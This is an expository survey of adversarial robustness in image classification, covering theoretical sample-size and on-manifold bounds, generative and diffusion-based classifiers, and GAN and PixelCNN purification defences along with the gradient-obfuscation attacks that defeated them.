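### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same two-Gaussian set-up but assumes that the learner does not know the means. The classes have means θ and −θ, whose coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and the noise has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A single example x with label y = ±1 is then enough to build a classifier, with y·x as its weights, that has an error of at most 1% with high probability.

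Robustness to an L∞ change of ε takes more. Averaging the examples works, for ε up to 1/4, once the number of examples n reaches a constant times

ε²√d

and no method of any kind works if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples therefore grows roughly as √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, leaving constants aside.

The proof uses the attack from the previous example, with estimated means in place of true ones. After n noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of the means is a pair z and −z, and with few examples the coordinates of z are small. If they are all smaller than ε, the attacker can shift images by z towards the other class. As far as the learner can tell, both classes then have the same distribution. The same shift works against every learning method, so these adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers.

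In this model, anyone who knew θ could classify robustly, so the weakness does come from not knowing the distribution. But the lower bound covers every procedure that starts from the same n examples, including one that fits a generative model to them and applies Bayes' rule. Modelling the data can help only if it adds information the examples lack, such as more data or a correct assumption about the form of their distribution.

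Building a correct assumption about the data into a classifier can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed images whose pixels are all −1 or +1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. Linear classifiers without the rounding still need many. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

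Their experiments suggest that a shortage of data also limits robustness on real images. An adversarially trained network classified attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with over 600,000 training images, as the training set grew, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

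However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that extra training data can help or hurt adversarially trained models on unaltered test inputs, or do first one and then the other as the training set grows. It also cites an earlier proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

### Mistakes on the data manifold

The argument that knowing p(x) would make a classifier robust depends on adversarial examples lying off the data manifold. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed that, under certain assumptions, every classifier also has adversarial examples on the manifold.

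They assume that a generator g turns a vector z of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that g is smooth. In the simplest case this means that changing z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If a classifier divides the images into two equally common classes, the share of images that it can be made to relabel by a perturbation of L2 length η is at least

2Φ(η/L) − 1

and the perturbed image is itself an output of the generator. For η = 2L the share is 95%.

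The reason is that in many dimensions, most points z from a Gaussian distribution are close, relative to their length, to any boundary that divides the space into equally probable halves. A flat boundary has the fewest points near it, and even then 95% of them lie within a distance of 2, while a typical z has a length of about √d. If the images are scaled to have the same typical length as z and L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

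Fawzi and colleagues compared this kind of bound with real networks, using a GAN with d = 100 as the generator for CIFAR-10. The figures below give the perturbation size, as a share of the image's length, that is enough to change the answer for a quarter of the images.

| | Theoretical limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image must be one the GAN can generate | 10% | 0.48% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
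| Any perturbed image | 10% | 0.023% | 0.020% | 0.20% |

For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the nearest mistake is about 30 times closer when the attacker may leave the GAN's manifold. The smallest adversarial perturbations therefore tend to lead off the manifold, which is a premise of the argument. But the networks also make mistakes on the manifold, at distances well under 1% of the image's norm, and a model of p(x) gives no grounds for rejecting those. The GAN only approximates the real distribution, so the on-manifold figures may be partly due to its flaws.

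Their paper also contains a positive result for generative modelling. Any classifier can be modified by replacing each input with the nearest image that g can produce before classifying it. The modified classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than half the on-manifold distance. If an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, the nearest generated image to x′ is no further from x′ than x is, so it lies within twice the length of the perturbation from x. If that is still less than the on-manifold distance, the answer cannot change. A perfect generator could therefore remove most of the advantage an attacker gains by leaving the manifold, but it would not fix mistakes on the manifold itself.

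Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) studied such mistakes on data whose manifold is known exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier classifies each point by which sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

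They then attacked it while keeping each point on its own sphere. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The density is the same everywhere on a sphere, so these adversarial examples are exactly as probable as the points they came from and could not be detected by computing the true p(x).

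Gilmer and colleagues proved that this does not depend on the network. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. With an error rate of 1% this is 0.10, and with one mistake in ten million it is still only 0.23. The trained networks came close to the limit.

A person who knows how the data arise can still solve this problem by checking whether the length of x exceeds 1.15. That rule makes no mistakes and tolerates any perturbation shorter than 0.15. Knowing the distribution is therefore enough for robustness on the spheres, unlike on the Gaussian classes with faint differences, although p(x) alone cannot detect an attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) proves that the distances between data points also yield a robust classifier. For a suitable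 threshold, nearly all points on the inner sphere lie within that distance of each other, while points on the outer sphere lie farther than that from every other point.

But the solution has to be exactly right. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, which suits the task. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million, it made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and an attacker could still fool the network. When they started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. A learned generative classifier with a tiny error rate would have the same limit.

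David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied both kinds of perturbation on image data. They approximated the manifold with learned generative models, and also used a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew. They found that ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but that adversarial examples also existed on it. They regarded those on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors, which an attacker finds more efficiently than testing on held-out images would. Training on them improved accuracy on unaltered images. If this is right, better knowledge of the manifold should make a classifier more accurate without necessarily making it robust to perturbations that leave the manifold.

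### Whether photographs are like these examples

The impossibility results may not apply to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST by constructing an artificial set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest mistake was 1.3. The shape of the MNIST distribution therefore allows much greater robustness at the same accuracy. The limit that Fawzi and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10, a tenth of the image's L2 norm, is also several times the usual L2 perturbation budget of 0.5.

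Another reply comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, 2020), which found that in standard image datasets, images with different labels are more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart. A classifier could therefore, in principle, correctly label every image in these datasets and everything within the budget around each one.

This reply is weaker than it looks because it concerns the images in a dataset, not the distributions they were drawn from. In the first Gaussian example, no classifier does better than chance at a budget of 0.1, even though sampled images from opposite classes are much further apart than that. The largest pixel difference between two random images from opposite classes averages more than 4, and even for the closest of 100 million such pairs it would be about 3, or thirty times the budget.

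The better reply is that people seem to be robust. A person usually sees no change in a photograph altered by 8/255 per pixel. Schmidt and colleagues objected to the result of Fawzi and colleagues on this ground, since a bound that holds for every classifier also holds for human vision and so cannot explain why networks fail where people succeed. Fawzi and colleagues had already seen this implication. They wrote that if people really are robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs. A separate generator for each class, for example, would break the smoothness assumption.

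Human robustness is good evidence that photographs contain strong differences as well as faint ones, and therefore that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. It does not show that people are robust because they model p(x). In the example with one strong pixel, the robust classifier works by ignoring 784 pixels that an accurate model of the data would include.

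## Classifying with a generative model

A generative classifier fits a density p(x | y) to the images of each class and uses Bayes' rule to classify a new image. In practice, it adds log p(y) to the log-likelihood log p(x | y) for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. The Gaussian examples showed that this procedure can be fragile even when the densities are exact, so only experiments can show whether a learned generative classifier resists attack.

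### Refusing improbable images

Suppose the models of 3s and 7s give an image log-likelihoods of −90 and −95. The image is about 148 (e⁵) times as probable among 3s as among 7s, and Bayes' rule gives a 99.3% chance that it is a 3. But if typical digits have log-likelihoods of about −60, this image is roughly ten trillion (e³⁰) times less probable than a typical 3. Both models fit the image badly, but the label's probability depends only on the difference between their log-likelihoods, as with the picture of a shoe.

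A program can guard against this by also checking the raw scores. If the scores of genuine digits are roughly normal with a mean of −60 and a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of −72 would reject the image that scored −90 but fewer than 1% of genuine digits.

An attacker then has to change the label while keeping the score above −72. How much harder this makes the attack depends on the data. In the example with 784 faint pixels it was no harder, because the attacked images were as probable as natural ones. The threshold also lets the attacker make the program reject images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

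### The Boltzmann machine test

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first direct test in December 2014, in their paper on the linear explanation. They asked whether generative training would constrain a network more tightly, or teach it to be confident only about real data. Few generative models of the time suited the test. Some computed labels in a way that had no usable gradient. Others needed a discriminative classifier on top to be accurate, and an attack might have fooled only the classifier.

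The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which Goodfellow helped develop in 2013, had neither problem. It models images and labels jointly with a single energy function, so the unknown constant Z is the same for every label and cancels. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test digits, slightly less than the 0.94% for a maxout network trained without adversarial examples. Under attack with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 97.5%, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network.

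Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that some other form of generative training might still help, but that being generative is "not alone sufficient". The summary at the end of their paper is blunter, listing models of the input distribution as "not resistant". They tested only one model on one dataset, which supports only the more careful wording. They also reported the machine's error rate but not the probability it assigned to the altered digits, so a threshold on p(x) might have caught some of them.

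### Analysis by synthesis

Lukas Schott and colleagues had much more success with *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, their program searches each model for the code that best reproduces the image, then compares how well the models account for it. Vision scientists call this approach analysis by synthesis.

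A simplified version shows why it might resist small perturbations. Suppose a program measures the L2 distance from an image to the nearest 3 and the nearest 7 that the decoders can produce, and gets 2 and 6. A perturbation of length δ in any direction can raise the first distance by at most δ and lower the second by at most δ, so the answer stays 3 if δ is below 2.

The argument assumes that the search finds the nearest image, and it applies only to L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, the usual L∞ limit on MNIST, produces an L2 distance of 8.4. Schott and colleagues therefore also tested their model against a wide range of attacks, including one designed for it. They found the model more robust than earlier networks, and many of the perturbations that fooled it also made the digit look ambiguous to people.

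In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma similarly found that their classifiers, also built from deep generative models, resisted attacks better than discriminative networks. Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood caught many adversarial examples.

MNIST is an unusually easy case, however, because its digits are nearly black and white and simple thresholding already helps.

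### How little a label contributes

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2020), Ethan Fetaya and colleagues tried to build robust generative classifiers for images other than digits. They succeeded on the digits of MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They also proved that a near-optimal generative classifier can still have adversarial examples that cannot be detected from its likelihoods.

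They traced much of the trouble to maximum likelihood training, which barely rewards a model for using the label. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 needs 3 bits to encode each of an image's 3,072 values, or 9,216 bits in total. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits on average, which is less than 0.04% of the total. A model that ignored the label would therefore achieve almost the same likelihood but be useless as a classifier.

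An attacker might exploit the same arithmetic. The likelihood adds up contributions from every patch of sky, fur and sensor noise. If the model of cats fits some faint texture 10 bits better than the model of dogs, adding that texture to a picture of a dog could outweigh the evidence from the dog's shape.

### When foreign images are more probable

Rejecting improbable images works only if strange images get low likelihoods. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images.

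This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose images have 784 independent pixels, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image is then a constant minus half its squared length. A typical image has a squared length of 784, which lowers its log-density by 392. An image with half the usual contrast has a squared length of 196, which lowers it by only 98. The low-contrast image therefore has e²⁹⁴ times the density of a typical one. The real data would still practically never contain it, because there are so many more typical images that their number outweighs their lower density.

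A program could also reject images whose probability is suspiciously high, but an attacker can aim for the normal range. Even changes that aren't meant to deceive can go unnoticed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested likelihood scores from a diffusion model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. The scores detected blur and Gaussian noise, but detected fog and frost less reliably.

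### Comparing denoising errors

The main purpose of that paper was to turn a diffusion model into a robust classifier. One can train such a model with labels, so that it predicts the noise in a noisy image given the label "cat" or "dog". The classifier adds random noise to the image, has the network predict that noise once for each label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The error is an average over many noise levels t:

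error(y) = E[ wₜ ‖predicted noise(xₜ, t, y) − true noise‖² ]

p(y | x) = exp(−error(y)) / Σ exp(−error(y′))

where xₜ is the image with noise of level t added and wₜ is a weight. Errors of 12 for "cat" and 14 for "dog" would give the cat 88%. Minus the error is, up to a constant, the lower bound on log p(x | y) that diffusion models are trained to raise. Using it in Bayes' rule is exact only if the bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the same amount for every label, which nobody can guarantee.

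On its own, this classifier kept an accuracy of 35.94% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of 8/255. Chen and colleagues noticed that its denoising errors were unusually large on adversarial examples, and added a preliminary stage. In five gradient steps, the program changes the input by up to 8/255 per value to lower the denoising error computed without any label, which should make the image more probable. This is a form of purification. They called the combination the robust diffusion classifier, and compared it with other models on 512 test images:

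| Classifier | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM, an energy-based classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarial training for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

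Both adversarially trained networks also used images from a diffusion model as extra training data. Each does best against the kind of perturbation it trained on, and the one trained on L2 perturbations resists them better than the robust diffusion classifier does. The diffusion classifier's advantage is that it can be built without assuming which norm an attacker will use.

The result is hard to credit to Bayes' rule, because the score-based generative classifier also uses the rule and the attack reduced its accuracy to zero. That classifier is also built from a model that learns to denoise, but it computes log p(x | y) by integration instead of averaging denoising errors. The two classifiers differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the averaging matters.

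An attempt to speed up the method suggests more clearly that robustness depends on how the network is trained. Chen and colleagues modified the network to predict the noise for all ten labels in one pass. When trained with the cross-entropy loss, a discriminative objective, it reached 82.48% accuracy on ordinary test images, but its robust accuracy was 0% and the images it generated looked like noise. They then trained the same architecture to imitate the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model, which gave the 75.67% in the table. They suspect that having to remove noise forces a network to learn robust features, though they say they don't fully understand the difference.

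Robustness also depends heavily on how accurate the diffusion model is. Chen and colleagues derived the ideal denoiser for a finite set of images and found that the resulting classifier had a robust accuracy of 100%. This classifier works much like a comparison with stored examples, favouring the class whose images lie closest to the input. But the set includes the test images, so an altered test image is within 8/255 of its stored original, while images with other labels are usually much further away. The result shows that comparing an image with the right examples can be robust, but it is weak evidence that a model that has to generalise to images it has never seen would be robust too.

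### How far to trust the attacks

Robustness figures for the robust diffusion classifier need particular care because the classifier uses random noise and runs an optimisation on each input. RobustBench excluded methods that do either. Chen and colleagues built their own adaptive attacks, which used AutoAttack to update the images but gave it different gradients or losses.

Computing the exact gradient through all five steps of the preliminary stage takes too much memory, so the main test used gradients computed as if this stage left the image unchanged. To check this approximation, the stage was cut to one step and attacked both ways. Robust accuracy was 69.53% with the exact gradient and 69.92% with the approximation. The small gap is reassuring for one step, but it could be larger for five.

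Another attack searched for wrongly classified images that already had a low denoising error, so that the preliminary stage would not change them. It was slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 77.54%. An attack that tried to match the class scores of a target image from another class left accuracy at 90.04%, a little above the accuracy on clean images. Because that attack failed, it adds almost nothing to the evidence.

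The same doubt applies to a more striking result with StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It reduced the accuracy of the network trained against L∞ perturbations to 2.93%, while that of the diffusion classifier without its preliminary stage was 93.55%, the same as without an attack. The classifier may be very robust to such distortions, or the attack may be badly suited to it.

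Randomness could also be obstructing the attacks. The preliminary stage normally uses one randomly chosen noise level per step. In a less random version that used all of them, robust accuracy fell from 71.68% to 2.34% when an ordinary classifier supplied the label, but only from 80.07% to 73.24% when the diffusion classifier did. The last two figures come from the slower network, which handles one label at a time. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of randomness to a smoother loss, and measured little random variation in the diffusion classifier's gradients. The comparison is good evidence that the diffusion classifier itself contributes to robustness, since the less random preliminary stage provides almost none without it.

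With 512 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about two percentage points, so the lead of 4.77 points over adversarial training is not decisive. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, at 53.12% against 42.67%, but that test used only 128 images. On 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the lead was less than two points.

The classifier is also slow. The fast version takes 1.43 seconds per image on a single graphics card, and the version that handles one label at a time takes 9.86 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. This makes strong attacks slow too, since each attack has to run the classifier many times.

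### Proofs for diffusion classifiers

The same group tried to prove some of what had been taken on trust. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) begins with the diffusion classifier without the preliminary stage. This classifier's scores are averages over Gaussian noise added to the image. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one. As long as the network's outputs stay within a fixed range, the averages can't change much, however sharply those outputs respond to changes in the input.

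This limits how fast the scores can change, and the limit does not grow with the number of pixels. But the certified radius is small. It can never exceed 0.39 in L2 distance, and on CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.156, which corresponds to changing every colour value by less than one step out of 255.

For larger radii, Chen and colleagues turned to randomised smoothing, with its vote over noisy copies of the image. The original diffusion classifier estimates how probable a clean image is under each label, so it is poorly suited to voting on noisy ones. They derived a version that estimates the probability of an image that already contains a known amount of noise, and makes its comparisons only at higher noise levels. The certified radius is then

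R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on any other class's share. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.82.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the share that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate was:

| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
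|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

At the three smaller radii, these figures are 4 to 6 points above those of DensePure, the previous leader, which removes noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0.

These certificates do not confirm the 75.67% from the earlier paper, because they cover smaller changes and apply to a different classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. A radius of 1.0 is only enough for a change of 4.6/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. But the certificates are proofs, with only a small chance of error from estimating the votes.

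Chen and colleagues estimate that classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 10⁸ to 10⁹ runs of the network. Their stated settings of 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 100 or 1,000 noise levels multiply to a tenth of that, or 10⁷ to 10⁸ runs. The method already reduces the computation considerably by using the same random noise for every label, so that an unusually difficult draw affects all the labels alike. For ImageNet's many classes, it also discards unlikely labels after a quick comparison.

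### Shape, shortcuts and human judgement

Generative classifiers may also resemble human vision in ways that are easy to confuse with resistance to attack. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos examined classifiers made from text-to-image models. These classifiers made mistakes that matched people's unusually well, and they relied much more on an object's shape than on its texture, whereas ordinary networks tend to do the opposite. But a classifier that relies on shape in ordinary pictures may still respond to a faint pattern that an attacker has computed to fool it.

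In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak study shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. A discriminative model can stop learning once it can predict the label from the grass, while a model of p(x | y) has to account for the cow as well. The researchers report that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on realistic tests where such cues fail, though they call the computation needed to run generative classifiers "impractically high". Adversarial examples test a different kind of robustness, because they are chosen to fool a particular classifier.

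Tal Golan and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). They synthesised images on which two models disagreed strongly, then asked people what the images showed. The analysis-by-synthesis model predicted people's judgements best on MNIST, and an energy-based classifier did on CIFAR-10, though no model predicted them perfectly. This is evidence that modelling the distribution of images brings a classifier closer to human perception. The experiment did not measure how small a perturbation could fool a classifier, since the synthesised images did not have to stay close to natural ones.

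### Autoregressive classifiers

Diffusion classifiers are slow partly because they estimate a bound on the likelihood from many noisy copies of the image. Autoregressive models compute a likelihood directly. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) classified images with visual autoregressive (VAR) models. These models encode an image as grids of discrete tokens and predict each grid from the coarser ones before it. One pass through the network computes the probability of all the image's tokens given one label.

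The basic version labelled 83.30% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It made errors partly because tiny changes to the encoded image altered 69% of its tokens and noticeably shifted the likelihood, even though the decoded picture looked the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten slightly altered copies raised accuracy to 88.26%. The final version, which also uses the coarse grids first to discard unlikely classes, reached 89.32%, close to the 90.30% of a diffusion classifier, with 89 times less computation. It still needed over a thousand times as much computation as ResNet-50, an ordinary network that scored 91.90%.

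Because the likelihood is a product over tokens, one can also compare each token's probability with and without a label. In one example, this comparison shows which parts of a picture support "little blue heron" over "goose".

As the model grew across four sizes, its images improved, with FID falling from 12.00 to 5.26, but its classification accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. Chen, Inouye and Gao explain that larger models can predict the fine detail from the coarse structure even when given the wrong label, so the label contributes less to the likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues had identified the same weakness in maximum likelihood training. Fine-tuning the model to lower an image's likelihood under wrong labels raised the smallest model's accuracy to 88.68% and improved its images, but the largest model still reached only 71.64%.

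The human-like robustness of diffusion classifiers did not carry over to the VAR classifier either. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the diffusion classifier scored 53.7%, ResNet-50 45.5% and the VAR classifier 34.0%. Chen, Inouye and Gao infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches probably comes from learning to denoise rather than from being generative. This inference fits the cross-entropy experiment on diffusion classifiers.

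They did not test adversarial perturbations. The tokens' instability is a bad sign, since an attacker could search for the small change that alters them most harmfully. A proper test would need an adaptive attack, because converting an image to discrete tokens hides the gradient much as rounding does.

More recent work has returned to simpler generative classifiers, with a different notion of robustness. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) perturbs the fitted distribution rather than the input. It defines a prediction's robustness as the smallest perturbation, measured by a parameter δ, that could change it, and shows how to compute this efficiently. For example, if an image is four times as probable among 3s as among 7s, and the digits are equally common, the label stays the same under any error in that ratio smaller than a factor of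 four. This measures how much a label depends on the accuracy of the learned densities, but an attacker can still alter the ratio itself by changing the image.

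## Cleaning inputs with a generative model before classifying them

Generative models can also protect an ordinary classifier instead of replacing it. In purification, a purifier g changes the input image x into a similar one that is more likely under a generative model. The classifier f then labels the purified image, so the output is f(g(x)) instead of f(x).

Adding a purifier to a classifier requires no retraining. Training the purifier takes only natural images, so the defence, unlike adversarial training, does not assume a particular norm or budget for the attacker. It does assume that an attack moves the image off the data manifold and that the purifier moves it back to a point with the right label.

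### Searching for the nearest generated image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN as the purifier. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images and kept its generator G. Their program then handles each new image x in four steps:

1. Draw a random vector z and measure the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
2. Take L gradient steps on z to reduce this error, leaving the generator's weights alone.
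3. Repeat from R random starting vectors and keep the vector z* with the smallest error.
4. Classify G(z*) in place of x.

With the usual settings of L = 200 steps and R = 10 restarts, each image takes 2,000 gradient steps. The restarts matter because the error has many local minima. A search that starts from a vector that generates a 7 may settle on the 7 that looks most like the input, even if some 3 would fit better.

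An attacker can add faint speckle to an image of a 3, but a generator trained on clean digits should have no vector z that produces the speckled image. The nearest image it can make should then be a clean 3.

The first results were very good. On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers against attacks that used full knowledge of the defence. Under FGSM with ε = 0.3, Defense-GAN raised accuracy from 2–33% to 95.6–98.9%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, it raised accuracy from at most 14% to at least 91.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, the defended classifiers were 62.9–89.6% accurate under FGSM.

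Some details in the paper look less reassuring in hindsight. When the search ran for too many steps, accuracy on attacked digits fell because the generator began to reproduce parts of the perturbation it was supposed to leave out. Under white-box attack, one classifier's accuracy was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. Samangouei and colleagues explained that an attacker has to carry the gradient back through every step of the search. That might make an attack hard to compute, but it doesn't make harmful perturbations any rarer.

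### Adjusting one pixel at a time

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that gives the probability of each colour value given the values before it. They found that images adversarially altered by 8/255 had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones. Random noise also lowered the likelihood, although it did much less harm to the classifier.

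Purifying an image ideally means finding the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. Nobody can compute that exactly for a PixelCNN, so the program goes through the image in order and greedily replaces each colour value with the most probable one within 16 steps of the original, given the values it has already chosen.

On CIFAR-10, purification raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The 70% in the paper's abstract came from combining purification with a classifier trained on FGSM examples. That version also left an image unchanged if its likelihood was above a threshold, which Song and colleagues acknowledged they had set with the possible attacks in mind.

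Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by taking gradients through the purification process. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. Producing 100 of them took about ten hours. They took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find, but promised to release their code and invited others to try.

### Hidden gradients

The invitation did not stand for long. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. This can happen in several ways:

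- the defence contains a step with no derivative, or one that is numerically unstable, so the gradient is missing or wrong;
- the defence uses random numbers, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next;
- the defence runs a long loop, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back through it.

Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each. For a missing derivative they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier g forwards, but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged:

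∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is reasonable because a good purifier changes an image only slightly. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If the defence runs a long loop, the attacker can often search over a different variable. Against Defense-GAN, the attacker searches over z for an image G(z) that is close to x and that the classifier mislabels. The gradient then passes through the generator once instead of through hundreds of search steps.

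BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN was harder to break because its purifier is imperfect. For every test image tried, a search over z found an adversarial digit that the generator itself could produce. The average L2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A perfect purifier would leave these digits unchanged, so accuracy on them would be 0%. The actual purifier tends to return a slightly different digit, which often spoiled the attack. Using BPDA instead, Athalye and colleagues reduced the real system's accuracy to 55%.

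Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, removed most of Defense-GAN's remaining protection. They also searched over z, but added random noise to G(z) and averaged the attack's objective over 100 draws of the noise. The resulting digits stay misclassified even when Defense-GAN's search ends at a nearby point. They limited the change to the same size as in the earlier attack, an L2 length of about 4, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14.

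| Defence | First claimed | Athalye and colleagues | Jalal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 46% | 9% | – |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST, L2 of about 4 | 96% | 55% | 3% |

The 3% was measured with the search settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, with 20,000 steps. With the original 200 steps, it was 5%. The first claim for Defense-GAN was based on different attacks, so the budgets in that row are not strictly the same, but this difference explains little of the fall from 96% to 3%.

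The original Defense-GAN results already gave reason to doubt the defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could in principle have turned every 3 into a 7, and it should have reduced any classifier's accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues point out that when an unlimited attack fails, its search for a perturbation must have got stuck.

Better gradients would not have made Defense-GAN's approach work, because the classifier makes mistakes on the generator's own images. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem guarantees a perfect purifier's robustness only up to half the distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier gets wrong. That distance is 2.1, so the guarantee extends to about 1.05, which is less than the 1.45 needed to fool the undefended classifier. The theorem gives a lower bound, so purification could do better, but on these figures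 a perfect generator would make the attacker's perturbation only about one and a half times as long.

### What a poor generator costs

Purification changes every image, including those nobody has attacked. If the generator cannot reproduce the stripes on a cat, the classifier receives an image of the cat without them.

In theory this problem goes away if GAN training converges and the networks are large enough. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the average distance from a natural image to the nearest generated one then shrinks to zero. But they warned that a badly trained GAN would lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. In their main experiments they claimed robustness only on small greyscale images, and Athalye and colleagues note that nobody had shown Defense-GAN to work on CIFAR-10.

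PixelDefend keeps the purified image close to the input, which limits the loss of accuracy on clean images but doesn't prevent it. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% and a VGG network's fell from 89% to 82%. Allowing larger changes would remove larger perturbations, but if the limit were high enough, every input would turn into the same most probable image.

### Adding noise and removing it

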